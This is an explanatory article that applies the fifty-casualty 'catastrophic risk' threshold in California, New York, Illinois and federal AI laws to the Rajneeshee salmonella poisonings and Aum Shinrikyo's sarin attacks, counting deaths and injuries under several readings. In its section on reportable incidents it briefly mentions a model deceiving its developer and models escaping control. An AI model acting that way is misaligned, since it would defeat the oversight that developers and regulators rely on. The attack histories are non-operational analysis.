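# Past chemical, biological and radiological attacks measured against the fifty-casualty threshold in AI law

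## What the fifty-casualty threshold says and how to apply it to a past attack

A chemical, biological or radiological (CBR) attack is a deliberate release of a toxic chemical, a germ or toxin, or radioactive material to harm people. Such attacks are rare, and until recently they concerned mainly police, armies and public-health agencies, but they now also matter to AI law. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on "frontier" AI models, the largest and most capable general-purpose systems, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, and a federal bill would cover the whole country. All four texts require AI developers to plan for "catastrophic risk". The threshold in each is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and each lists help with a CBR or nuclear weapon first among the ways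 a model might cause such harm.

The best-known CBR attacks by terrorists and lone offenders each killed far fewer than fifty people, so none would meet the threshold on deaths alone. The salmonella poisonings in Oregon in 1984 killed nobody, the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, and the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed fewer than twenty. The threshold also counts serious injuries, and most such attacks hurt many more people than they killed. Whether a given attack would have met the definition therefore depends a good deal on what counts as a "serious" injury, which none of the four texts defines.

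### The definition in SB 53

California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025, and the others borrow its wording. It requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore determines which dangers a company must plan for and does not affect how the state punishes an attacker.

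The definition in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA, begins with "a foreseeable and material risk", so a developer has to judge in advance what its model could lead to. The statute gives no probability at which a risk becomes material, which leaves it unclear whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a very deadly attack would qualify.

The risk must be that the developer's handling of a model "will materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the only or main cause, since a person still has to make the weapon and release it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature first passed it, set a stricter test. Harm by a human attacker counted against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the attacker's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence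 of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. SB 53 has no such test. It only excludes harm from a model combined with other software where the model itself did not contribute materially.

No frontier model existed during the attacks of the twentieth century and the early 2000s, so none of them meets the requirement that a model materially helped the attackers. To apply the threshold to a past attack, one has to assume that this requirement was met and look only at the size of the harm.

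Under the weapons clause, that help must be "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Two other clauses cover models that commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, and models that escape their developer's or user's control. Neither has much to do with a human attacker who asks a model for advice.

SB 53 also excludes risk from information that the public can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). The exclusion would cover a published textbook passage that someone found using a chatbot. It is less clear whether it covers advice that uses public facts to diagnose one person's particular mistakes, since the diagnosis itself is not public even if each fact is. Because the exclusion covers "information"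 and the weapons clause covers "assistance", one could fairly argue that such tailored help stays within the definition, though no court appears to have ruled on this in the published record.

An attack can meet the harm requirement through either the casualty test or the property test, which requires more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible", so data and intellectual property can count as well as buildings. A separate provision excludes loss of equity value, so a fall in share prices after an attack does not count toward the $1 billion. The law does not specify how to treat several other major costs of a CBR attack. Decontaminating a building looks like repairing damaged property, but lost trade, medical bills and police overtime look much less like property damage. A figure for the "economic cost" of an attack will usually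 combine all of these.

### The single incident

Both kinds of harm must arise from "a single incident". That phrase introduces the list of things a model must have done, including helping with a weapon, so if it applied only to property damage, the casualty test would have no link to weapons. SB 53 can be misread that way because no comma separates the phrase from the word "property". The federal bill adds the comma and removes the doubt.

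What counts as one incident is less clear, because SB 53 does not define the term. An earlier draft referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing. The enacted text keeps only "incident". A court that compared the two versions could well conclude that the legislature no longer wanted to add up the victims of a campaign, such as letters posted on different days or poisonings at several restaurants over some weeks.

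The wording could also support a different reading, because it describes the single incident as one "involving a frontier model" that provides the assistance. The incident might be the episode in which the model helped to create the weapon, and harm from several later releases could all arise from it. This reading is less natural than taking the incident to be the attack, but it is arguable, and it would change the result for an attacker who makes one batch and uses it several times. For a past attack with more than one release, it makes sense to count the casualties under both readings and see whether the result changes.

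### Fifty-one people, and not only the dead

"More than 50" means at least fifty-one victims. Both deaths and serious injuries count toward the total, because the phrase is "the death of, or serious injury to", and each person counts once. Ten deaths and forty-one serious injuries would be enough, as would fifty-one serious injuries and no deaths.

Descriptions of the law often leave out serious injuries. CalMatters, a California news outlet, reported that the law covers cases where the technology can "kill more than 50 people" in a cyberattack. It mentioned people hurt by chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear weapons separately and without a number. In September 2025, less than three weeks before the bill became law, the same Assembly committee's second staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), also summarised catastrophic risks as those that would cause "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in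 damage". One page later, it gives the bill's actual wording, which includes serious injury.

This deaths-only reading contradicts the text. The error matters for CBR attacks because toxic gases and infections tend to make far more people ill than they kill. A reader who relied on the committee's synopsis would conclude that hardly any known terrorist attack of this kind came near the threshold.

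The other common error, a smaller one, is to count an attack with exactly fifty casualties as meeting the threshold. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal bill includes injuries but gives the figure as "50+". Fortune (2026) likewise described an Illinois bill, SB 3261, as covering fifty or more people. The difference will seldom matter in practice, because casualty counts for a large attack are rarely accurate to within one person.

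### Which laws use fifty and which use one hundred

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, sets the threshold at "more than fifty people" and has the same single-incident requirement, exclusions and rule on equity as SB 53. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats the two laws' definitions of catastrophic risk as the same.

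Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, now Public Act 104-0538. The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also sets the threshold at "more than 50 people" and otherwise follows California's law closely. It takes effect on the same day as New York's amended Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but its duty to publish a safety framework begins only in 2028.

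Representative Jay Obernolte put forward the federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July 2026. It uses the same figure of more than 50 people, but adds cyber weapons to the weapons clause and replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". The second change could matter for an attack that needed little expertise. Simple, unpublished help might count under the federal bill but not under the state laws, while expert advice that anyone could already find would count under neither. If Congress passed the bill, it would also displace much of the three state laws, and the summary from Trahan's office lists all three as targets.

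New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, set a higher threshold. It defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of "one hundred or more people", so an attack with exactly one hundred casualties would have counted. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) still gave New York's figure as 100 in July 2026, four months after the amendment had replaced it.

The other is Illinois SB 3444, a bill separate from the law that Illinois enacted. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as the bill calls itself, has the same figure of 100 or more, but would have used it to shield developers from liability for critical harms, provided they had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly and had published certain safety documents. The protection would have begun at the threshold, so a lower number would have favoured developers. Fortune's experts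 thought the bill unlikely to pass. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 without a vote of the full chamber, the last action on the official record in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

### What makes an injury serious

SB 53 uses three phrases for injury and defines none of them. Catastrophic risk involves "serious injury", some of the incidents that developers must report involve "bodily injury", and a rule on urgent warnings refers to "serious physical injury". New York and Illinois copied all three. Courts usually presume that a legislature chose different words for a reason, so a serious injury should be something more than a bodily injury, and it may not have to be physical. That reading could include lasting psychiatric harm, which is common among survivors of gas attacks, though nothing else in the text supports it.

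Other statutes give some guidance, and they support three readings of different width.

On the strict reading, an injury is serious if it threatens life or leaves lasting harm. Criminal law often uses this standard. For the federal crime of assault resulting in serious bodily injury, the Ninth Circuit's *8.8 Assault Resulting in Serious Bodily Injury*, a model jury instruction, lists a substantial risk of death, extreme physical pain, obvious and lasting disfigurement, and lasting loss of function in a part of the body. Section 10.00 of New York's Penal Law defines "serious physical injury" similarly, based on a substantial risk of death and protracted impairment of health. In a CBR attack, the strict reading counts a patient on a ventilator or a survivor with permanent damage to the lungs, eyes or nerves, but not someone who recovers after a night in hospital.

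California's criminal law defines serious bodily injury somewhat more broadly than federal law does. In the Cabrera case, the Supreme Court of California described a jury instruction that defined it as "a serious impairment of physical condition" and listed loss of consciousness, concussion and a broken bone as examples. Loss of consciousness can pass in a minute without lasting effects, so a person who collapsed after breathing a toxic gas and soon came round might meet this definition but not the federal one.

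The admission reading counts everyone a hospital admitted. Its best support is California's law on the abuse of elders and dependent adults, in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* (2025). The law defines "serious bodily injury" to include an injury that requires medical intervention, and it lists hospitalization as the first example. The reading is also practical, because hospitals record admissions and historians can often recover the number decades later, while few investigators followed up every victim to see who had lasting damage. But admissions depend partly on how cautious the hospital is and how many beds are available. After a chemical release, doctors may keep people overnight just to watch them, and an overwhelmed hospital may send home patients it would otherwise have admitted.

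On the broad reading, any harm that needed treatment is serious. The elder-abuse definition also gives this reading some support, because it covers medical intervention "including, but not limited to" a hospital stay, and eye drops given in an emergency department are arguably medical intervention. SB 53 also contains a general instruction that courts should construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. Even so, this is legally the weakest of the three readings, because it makes the word "serious" almost redundant in a statute that elsewhere refers to bodily injury without that qualifier. Even the broad reading excludes people who went to hospital out of fear and showed no sign of exposure. There are many such people after most well-known attacks, so counting everyone who went to hospital would overstate even the broad figure.

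The text does not make clear whether the strict or the admission reading is correct. Criminal law supports the strict reading, which also fits better with the word "catastrophic" in the defined term. The admission reading fits better with the purpose of the law, which imposes duties to plan and report and does not send anyone to prison. As a rough guide, an attack that meets the threshold on the strict reading also meets it on the other two, and one that fails on the broad reading fails on all three. The disputed attacks are those that meet it on the broad reading but not on the strict one.

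The meaning of "serious injury" is unlikely to be settled soon. California's Department of Technology must review several of the law's definitions every year, but only those that decide which models and developers the law covers, so the definition of catastrophic risk is not included. New York's new oversight office has wider power to make rules and could perhaps settle the meaning there. Otherwise, settling it would take an amendment or a lawsuit.

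### Risk beforehand and harm afterwards

A catastrophic risk can exist without anyone being harmed. SB 53 uses a second term, "critical safety incident", for events that a developer must report to the state. One of the four kinds is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The others are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. In California, a weight theft or loss of control is reportable only if it results in at least one death or bodily injury. The federal bill does not require a death or injury in either case.

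For a CBR attack with AI help, the relevant kind of critical safety incident is harm from a materialised risk, a phrase that can be read in two ways. Suppose a developer foresaw that its model might help someone kill hundreds of people, and an attacker then killed eight with the model's help. One can argue that the risk materialised on a smaller scale than foreseen. The more natural reading is that a risk of more than fifty casualties materialises only when more than fifty casualties occur. If that is right, the eight deaths would not by themselves be a critical safety incident, and the developer would have no duty to report them under this heading. Where the duty does apply, California allows fifteen days from discovery, and New York and Illinois allow seventy-two hours. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the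 developer to warn a suitable authority within twenty-four hours.

The federal bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model before any harm has happened. This would require a written finding of an "imminent catastrophic risk," which the bill defines as one that is present or impending.

An assessment of a past attack has to establish both the realised harm and the foreseeable risk. The realised harm is the recorded number of deaths and serious injuries and the cost of the damage. The foreseeable risk is a judgement about what a reasonable person would have expected before the release, knowing the material, the quantity and the place. The statutory definition of catastrophic risk concerns foreseeable risk, but realised harm is far easier to check and is usually the best evidence of that risk. The two can differ widely when an attack failed because of a blunder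 or bad weather.

### An invented attack on each reading

Suppose someone releases a toxic gas in a railway station. Six people die. Another thirty need intensive care and survive, forty more spend one night in hospital, and a further 900 get treatment and go home the same day. For the strict reading, suppose also that everyone in intensive care was in real danger of death and that the other survivors recovered fully.

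| Reading | People who count | Total | More than 50 (SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315, FRONTIER Act) | 100 or more (first RAISE Act, Illinois SB 3444) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths-only | 6 dead | 6 | No | No |
| Strict | 6 dead, 30 in intensive care | 36 | No | No |
| Admission | The same 36, and 40 admitted for a night | 76 | Yes | No |
| Broad | The same 76, and 900 treated and sent home | 976 | Yes | Yes |

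The total for the same attack ranges from six to nearly a thousand across the rows. A small change in the strict count could also reverse its result. If fifteen of the 940 less badly hurt people turned out years later to have permanent nerve damage, the strict total would rise from 36 to 51 and the attack would meet the threshold. Counts made in the first week might miss those fifteen people.

If the same harm were split evenly between two releases a week apart, each would have three dead, fifteen in intensive care, twenty admitted for a night and 450 sent home. Counting only deaths and admissions, each release has 38 casualties. Neither meets the threshold if each is its own incident, but together they do, with 76. On the broad reading, each has 488 casualties and meets the threshold alone. The single-incident requirement therefore matters most for mid-sized attacks.

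The property test does not change the result. Closing and cleaning a station might cost $20 million, a fiftieth of the $1 billion required. A fall in the railway company's share price would not count, even if it were larger.

If the gas had leaked out on an empty platform and hurt only four people, the actual harm would fall below the threshold on every reading. But a developer could still have faced a catastrophic risk if it had learned beforehand of a workable plan to release the gas at rush hour with its model's help.

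## The Rajneeshee salmonella poisonings in Oregon, 1984

In September 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food in the town of The Dalles with salmonella. At least 751 people fell ill. At a November 2001 hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Germs, Toxins and Terror* (2002), Senator Dianne Feinstein called the poisoning the only major documented bioterror attack on an American population in the past century. Nobody died, so whether it would have met the fifty-casualty threshold depends on how one counts the injured.

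### The commune and the county election

The Rajneeshees were followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, an Indian guru. In 1981 they moved to a ranch in Wasco County, whose county seat is The Dalles, and began building a town on the ranch. They soon quarrelled with their neighbours over land use, and hoped to win two of the three seats on the county's governing board in the November 1984 election.

According to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025), the Rajneeshees bused in more than 3,500 homeless people from across the country to register as voters, but even with them could expect only about 5,500 votes against 14,000. On 10 October the county clerk halted registration, which kept the newcomers from registering. By then Ma Anand Sheela, Rajneesh's secretary, who ran the commune, had also decided to make people in The Dalles too ill to vote. Pacific University's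 archive exhibit *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election* describes the restaurant poisonings as a "trial run" for election day.

In a smaller poisoning before that, on 29 August, people at the ranch gave contaminated water to visiting county commissioners. One of them, Judge William Hulse, spent two days in hospital by his own account (Turner and colleagues give four), and his doctor told him that he might have died. A second commissioner fell ill but did not go to hospital.

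### What the epidemiologists found

The main medical account is *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination* by Török, Tauxe and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA in 1997. It confirms 751 cases, with at least 45 people hospitalized (6%) and no deaths.

Investigators counted a person as a case if a laboratory grew the outbreak bacterium from their stool sample, which happened for 388 people, or if they had diarrhoea and at least three other symptoms from a list that included fever, vomiting and bloody stools. The illness also had to occur between 9 September and 10 October in someone who lived in or had visited The Dalles. The investigators found most cases by passive surveillance, relying on patients, doctors and laboratories to report them and using press releases to encourage reports.

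The outbreak came in two waves. Investigators could establish the first day of illness for 674 patients. Of these, 88 fell ill in the first wave, which peaked on 15 September, and 586 in the second, which peaked on 24 September. The local health department closed every salad bar in town on 25 September, and new cases then dropped quickly.

To trace the source, investigators looked for customers who had eaten at only one restaurant in the week before they fell ill. These cases firmly linked the illness to ten of the town's 38 restaurants. Eight of the ten had salad bars, compared with three of the other 28. At four restaurants, investigators also compared what sick customers and their healthy companions had eaten, and they linked the illness to the salad bar at all four. The implicated food varied by restaurant. It was lettuce at two restaurants and mainly potato salad at another. At the fourth,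 it was the mixed salads in the first wave and the blue cheese dressing in the second.

All 52 bacterial samples that the laboratory compared had the same plasmid profile, a kind of genetic fingerprint, so a single strain had reached the ten restaurants within a month. No common supplier, food or water source linked the restaurants, and no one could identify how the strain had reached them all.

### Why suspicion fell on food handlers

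Several of the same investigators had written to Oregon's state epidemiologist on 18 January 1985, on behalf of the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC). They suggested that restaurant workers might have contaminated the salad bars by accident, and reported no epidemiological evidence of deliberate contamination.

It was reasonable at the time to suspect that food workers had spread the infection, since public-health officials almost never saw deliberate poisoning. Salads are uncooked and pass through many hands. At eight of the restaurants, customers had confirmed cases only in the second wave. At seven of these, at least one employee had fallen ill by 20 September, before most of the customers did. At one restaurant, the shifts of a sick salad maker matched the dates on which customers caught the infection. Some infected workers had no symptoms, so they could have spread the bacteria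 without knowing it.

The theory had a serious gap, because nobody could explain how workers at so many restaurants had caught the same strain. The fuller analysis of 1997 also weakened the argument from timing. Among the restaurants involved only in the second wave, it found just five employees, at four restaurants, who had fallen ill before that wave began. Of the employees who ate from their own restaurant's salad bar, 54% became ill, compared with 30% of those who did not, which suggests that the salad bars infected many employees as well as customers.

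James Weaver, a congressman from Oregon, had already drawn that conclusion. In *The town that was poisoned*, a speech to the House of Representatives on 28 February, Weaver (1985) argued that the food handlers could not be the source. His best evidence came from private banquets at one of the restaurants. The same staff had prepared the banquet salad bars from the same ingredients, yet nobody who ate only at a banquet fell ill. The CDC letter gave a more innocent explanation, that banquet salad bars offered fewer dishes and stayed out for a shorter time. Weaver admitted that he had no direct evidence of sabotage, but he pointed to the Rajneeshees' feud with the county, their well-equipped medical laboratory and Judge Hulse's illness, and asked for a police investigation.

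Few people believed him. Critics called him paranoid and a "Rajneesh basher", and he later told Food Safety News that the Oregon press gave him "no credence". The authorities had considered the possibility of a crime during the outbreak. Investigators asked restaurant managers about strange incidents and disgruntled employees and passed anything suspicious to the police. The FBI reviewed the local inquiries, but none of this uncovered the plot.

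A split inside the commune exposed the attack. In September 1985 Sheela and several associates fled to Europe, and Rajneesh accused them at a press conference of a series of crimes. A joint state and federal task force searched the ranch on 2 October, nearly thirteen months after the first cases, and took a salmonella sample from the commune's medical centre. Laboratory tests could not distinguish it from the outbreak strain. By 29 October, according to the log of The Dalles Task Force (1985), detectives were interviewing Krishna Deva, the commune's former mayor, for up to six hours a day. Sheela pleaded guilty in 1986.

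### Counting the casualties

Nobody died, so the total is zero on the deaths-only reading. The total is also below the threshold on the strict reading, which requires danger to life or lasting harm. Some victims clearly qualify, such as a woman described by Turner and colleagues who gave birth to a baby in septic shock. Both barely survived. But even if all 45 hospital patients had been in danger of death, the total would be too low. It could reach fifty-one only if people who were not hospitalized had suffered lasting complications, and most salmonella infections clear up without treatment.

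Counting only hospital admissions gives 45, six short of the fifty-one that the statutes require. Including Judge Hulse, who fell ill before the period that the study covers, would make it 46. The attack falls below the threshold on this reading, but the count is too uncertain to give that result much weight. The figure is "at least" 45, and it comes from a system that relied on people reporting their own illness. The Dalles lies on an interstate highway, so some travellers may have been admitted to hospitals far away. The CDC letter also mentions another 117 people with stomach illness who did not quite meet the case definition. The investigators counted 751 cases, and at the same rate of admission, about 850 would have produced fifty-one hospital patients.

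Forty-five victims needed hospital care, but the Archives West guide to the *Rajneesh Legal Services Corporation records* mistakenly gives the figure as 45% of victims. That would be nearly 340 people, enough to put the attack far over the fifty-casualty threshold.

On the broad reading, the attack easily exceeds the threshold, although 751 is probably too high a figure. The case definition required symptoms or a positive test, but not treatment. Officials made employees of the affected restaurants give stool samples, and 19 of those who tested positive had no symptoms. Excluding all restaurant workers, 309 people tested positive, and most of them had presumably gone to a doctor or clinic because they felt ill. Some of those who met the definition by symptoms alone would have needed treatment too. The true figure is uncertain but almost certainly well above fifty.

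The property test adds nothing, since a few weeks of lost trade in a town of 10,500 people comes nowhere near $1 billion.

### One incident or several

All of these totals treat the outbreak as a single incident. There is a decent case for doing so, because one group carried out one plan against one town with one strain of bacteria, and doctors investigated the result as one outbreak. But members of the commune contaminated food on several occasions and at several restaurants. California's legislature also dropped the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from its bill, which weakens the case for counting these attacks together, since they look very much like a scheme.

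Dividing the attack into separate incidents makes no difference with the current figures. The admission count is below the threshold either way. The broad count very probably reaches it for the second wave alone, which had 586 of the cases with a known date. It may also reach it for a single restaurant, because four of the ten restaurants accounted for 283 cases among customers who had eaten at only one of them, an average of about 70 each.

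Whether the two waves count as one incident or two would matter if hospitals had admitted slightly more people. If the true number was 55, the whole outbreak would pass the threshold when only hospital admissions are counted. But if admissions followed the same pattern as cases, about seven would belong to the first wave and 48 to the second, and neither wave would pass alone. A less natural reading of SB 53 treats the "incident" as the episode in which a model helps to create the weapon. All the releases would then count together, along with the poisoning of the commissioners.

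### Whether salmonella is a biological weapon

For an attack like this one, the casualty test also depends on the weapons clause of SB 53, which does not define a biological weapon in the text AGORA reproduces. One could argue that salmonella, which gives most infected people a few days of diarrhoea, does not belong on the same list as nuclear weapons.

Federal criminal law, by contrast, treats salmonella as a biological agent. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines a biological agent as any microorganism capable of causing "death, disease, or other biological malfunction" in a living organism. Salmonella causes disease, and the definition does not require an agent to kill often. This part of the law distinguishes a weapon from a laboratory sample largely by purpose. For instance, the government may seize an agent if its type or quantity has no apparent peaceful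 justification. None of this was in force in 1984. The original definition, in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 101-298* (1990), came almost six years after the attack and also covered germs that cause disease without killing.

A California court would not have to follow the federal definition, though it would probably find it persuasive. SB 53's findings refer to "biological attacks", which fits what happened in The Dalles. Because the statute already has a separate test for the size of the harm, there is little reason to read a second size test into the word "weapon". Salmonella used in this way should therefore count as a weapon, though a court might doubt that advice about such a familiar germ amounts to "expert-level assistance".

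In practice, a developer could still overlook salmonella if it built its safeguards around the list of controlled pathogens and toxins printed in the record of the 2001 hearing. That list includes anthrax, plague and Ebola but not salmonella, even though Feinstein cited the Oregon attack, which made 751 people ill, in her opening remarks. Turner and colleagues note that the CDC does include salmonella in its ranking of potential biological weapons, in the second category.

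### An attack that was not meant to kill

The group wanted voters to stay at home and did not need to kill them. The commune's nurse, Ma Anand Puja, who prepared the attack, considered using the bacterium that causes typhoid fever but chose one that causes ordinary food poisoning, a much less dangerous disease. The absence of deaths was partly a choice, so it is poor evidence of what the same people could have done if they had wanted to kill. It was also partly luck, because the newborn and the mother nearly died. Krishna Deva later told investigators that, according to Sheela, Rajneesh had thought it best not to hurt people but had told them not to worry if a few died.

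The foreseeable risk was also larger than the harm that followed, because the September poisonings were only a test. Even if all the homeless newcomers had been able to vote, the group would have had to keep about 8,500 opponents at home to win. If that many people had fallen ill and hospitals had admitted 6% of them, admissions would have reached about 500, ten times the threshold. The Rajneeshees may never have been capable of an attack on that scale, and they gave up the idea once their voter scheme had failed and health officials were watching the town. Still, anyone who had known of the plan in August 1984 should have expected more than fifty people to be hospitalized.

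### When nobody knows there was an attack

SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within fifteen days of discovering it. For months, officials blamed the outbreak in The Dalles on poor food handling. If a model had helped the attackers, its developer would have had no reason to connect the outbreak with anything in its records, and the fifteen days might not have begun until the autumn of 1985.

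The same law requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from members of the public, who may become suspicious before officials do. Many local residents had suspected a plot, according to HeraldNet's *Bioterror attack haunts town*, and they voted in record numbers. But a report to the state has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Weaver could have described the salad bars, the banquets and the feud with the county, but he could not have known whether anyone at the ranch had asked a model for help. The developer could have checked, but it would not have known there was an attack to look for.

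## Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo, 1994 and 1995

Unlike the Rajneeshees, the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill. It twice released the nerve agent sarin among civilians, in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. By the latest official counts, the first attack killed eight people and the second fourteen. Both attacks fall well short of the AI laws' threshold of fifty if only deaths count. If serious injuries count too, Tokyo very probably meets the threshold, and whether Matsumoto does depends on whether a hospital stay makes an injury serious.

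### The sect, its money and its chemists

Shoko Asahara founded the group in 1984 as a yoga and meditation circle with fifteen followers, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. He came to want a theocratic state in Japan, led by himself. In February 1990 he and other members ran for the lower house of parliament, and all of them lost. That October the police searched one of the group's building sites and arrested followers. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, the group saw these setbacks as state persecution and armed itself. Its doctrine already allowed murder that served the group, and members had killed a lawyer and his family in 1989.

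Aum had far more money than most terrorist groups. Its money came from followers' donations and its own businesses, and estimates of its wealth run as high as $1 billion. One senior member looked into buying a nuclear weapon from the former Soviet Union. The group also recruited scientists, including chemists with advanced degrees, and built them a laboratory. The National Academies' *International Case Studies* (2024), an appendix to an American report on chemical terrorism, calls the result remarkable because making kilograms of nerve agent ordinarily requires state backing. It counts ten chemical attacks by the group between 1990 and 1995. Most were attempts to kill individuals, and in December 1994 members killed a man in Osaka with VX, another nerve agent.

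### Matsumoto, 27 June 1994

Aum had planned a new building in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan, but residents fought the plan in court and the group had to build something smaller. In the summer of 1994, it was waiting for a ruling on another property contract in the city and expected to lose. According to *松本サリン事件* ("The Matsumoto sarin incident"), by Japan's Ministry of Justice, Asahara ordered an attack to kill the judges and the people living around them. He first chose the courthouse as the target, then switched to the housing for court staff. Members released the sarin from a truck at night, and the wind carried it into nearby homes.

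Seven people who lived close to the truck died without reaching a hospital. An eighth, a woman the gas had left in a coma, died in August 2008. That is why medical papers from the 1990s give seven deaths and the government now gives eight. The National Academies' figure of five is too low, and may cover only the one apartment building its account mentions.

The main medical report is *Sarin poisoning in Matsumoto, Japan* (Morita, Yanagisawa and colleagues, Lancet, 1995). It estimates that the gas poisoned about 600 residents and rescue workers, and that hospitals admitted 58. A study of the rescue effort, *Unexpected nerve gas exposure in the city of Matsumoto*, also gives 58 admissions and adds that eight rescuers had mild symptoms. A later review, *What lessons can we learn from the Japanese sarin attacks?* (2005), makes clear that the 58 do not include the seven dead. It also reports that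 all 58 recovered, which cannot be right if the woman in the coma was one of them.

Totals for the injured vary much more, from about 140 to about 660, because they measure different things. The figure of 600 is an estimate of everyone the gas affected, including people who never saw a doctor. The systematic review *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack* reports that 272 people were treated on the day. The government's figure of about 140 covers people officials had certified for relief payments by March 2010, though an earlier version of the ministry's account attributes the same number to criminal trial records.

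Doctors in Matsumoto soon recognised the type of poisoning from blood tests, and a police laboratory identified sarin six days after the attack. The police took much longer to find the attackers. They first suspected a resident who had called for help, whose wife was the woman in the coma. Later that year, soil from beside an Aum building contained a chemical that sarin breaks down into. According to the National Academies, the police still held back, probably in part because Japanese law protected registered religious groups and did not forbid making chemical weapons.

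### Tokyo, 20 March 1995

In January 1995 the Japanese press began to report that Aum might be behind several crimes. Asahara expected a police raid and ordered an attack on the subway to prevent it, according to the ministry's account, *地下鉄サリン事件* ("The subway sarin incident"). During the morning rush hour on 20 March, five members boarded five trains on three lines that run through Kasumigaseki, the station for Tokyo's government district. They left bags of sarin leaking on the floor and got off.

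The death toll from the Tokyo attack has risen twice. Twelve was the usual figure for many years, and the courts convicted Asahara of twelve murders on the subway. The government's count now includes a thirteenth victim, and a fourteenth died in March 2020 after twenty-five years of illness. Many sources are therefore out of date. *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) still gives twelve, and *Sarin experiences in Japan* (Yanagisawa, Morita and Nakajima, 2006) gives nineteen for the two attacks combined, based on the earlier counts of twelve in Tokyo and seven in Matsumoto.

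More than 5,000 people sought medical care. The 2005 review classes 54 of them as severely poisoned and 984 as moderately poisoned, while Byers gives 54 and 980. Many accounts split the 54 into 17 critical and 37 severe cases, but this split is less well documented than the total.

The number of people admitted to hospital is less certain. The National Academies report that 493 of the 3,227 people who went to hospital were admitted. Because 3,227 is well below 5,000, this count may have stopped earlier or covered fewer hospitals, in which case 493 is also too low.

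St. Luke's, the best-documented hospital, took in 641 victims that day. *Sarin poisoning on Tokyo subway* (Ohbu, Yamashina and colleagues, 1997) reports that five arrived with their breathing or heart stopped. Two died and three recovered completely. Doctors admitted another 106 patients with mild to moderate symptoms, four of them pregnant, and sent everyone else home after six hours of observation.

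### The injured and the worried

Without the dead, the severe cases and the moderate cases, about 4,000 of the 5,000 people remain. Many writers call them the "worried well", people who went to hospital because they were afraid. A newspaper report from the time, quoted by the National Academies, gives this view some support. It blamed "the monsoon of psychogenic patients" for the strain on hospitals and said that the hospitals could have handled the truly injured.

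At least some of the 4,000 were hurt, however. St. Luke's doctors reported that the patients the hospital sent home had mild symptoms, and even a small dose of sarin narrows the pupils and dims the sight. More than 200 ambulance and hospital workers also fell ill from sarin on the victims' clothing. By 2010 the government had certified more than 5,800 people for relief payments, and it describes them as having suffered sarin poisoning. Officials may have been generous, since it was difficult by then to prove or disprove a mild case from 1995. The sarin probably caused physical harm to between 1,050 and 5,800 people, and the surviving records do not allow a much more exact estimate.

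### Who had lasting harm

Doctors first thought survivors had recovered well. In Matsumoto, Morita and colleagues found that almost all symptoms disappeared quickly and left no lasting effects in most people, though a few severely poisoned patients had abnormal brain-wave recordings for up to a month. Most Tokyo victims also lost their symptoms within weeks.

Later studies are less reassuring. One of the larger ones, *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* (Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2020), analysed questionnaires that 747 survivors filled in at yearly health checks between 2000 and 2009. Among those who answered, 79% had eyes that tired easily five years after the attack, and 78% did after fourteen years. Between 60% and 70% had blurred vision, compared with 2.3% of Japanese men in their forties in a national survey. From 2007 the questionnaire also asked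 about numbness in a limb, and about 40% reported it. Roughly a third scored high enough on a standard screening test to suggest post-traumatic stress.

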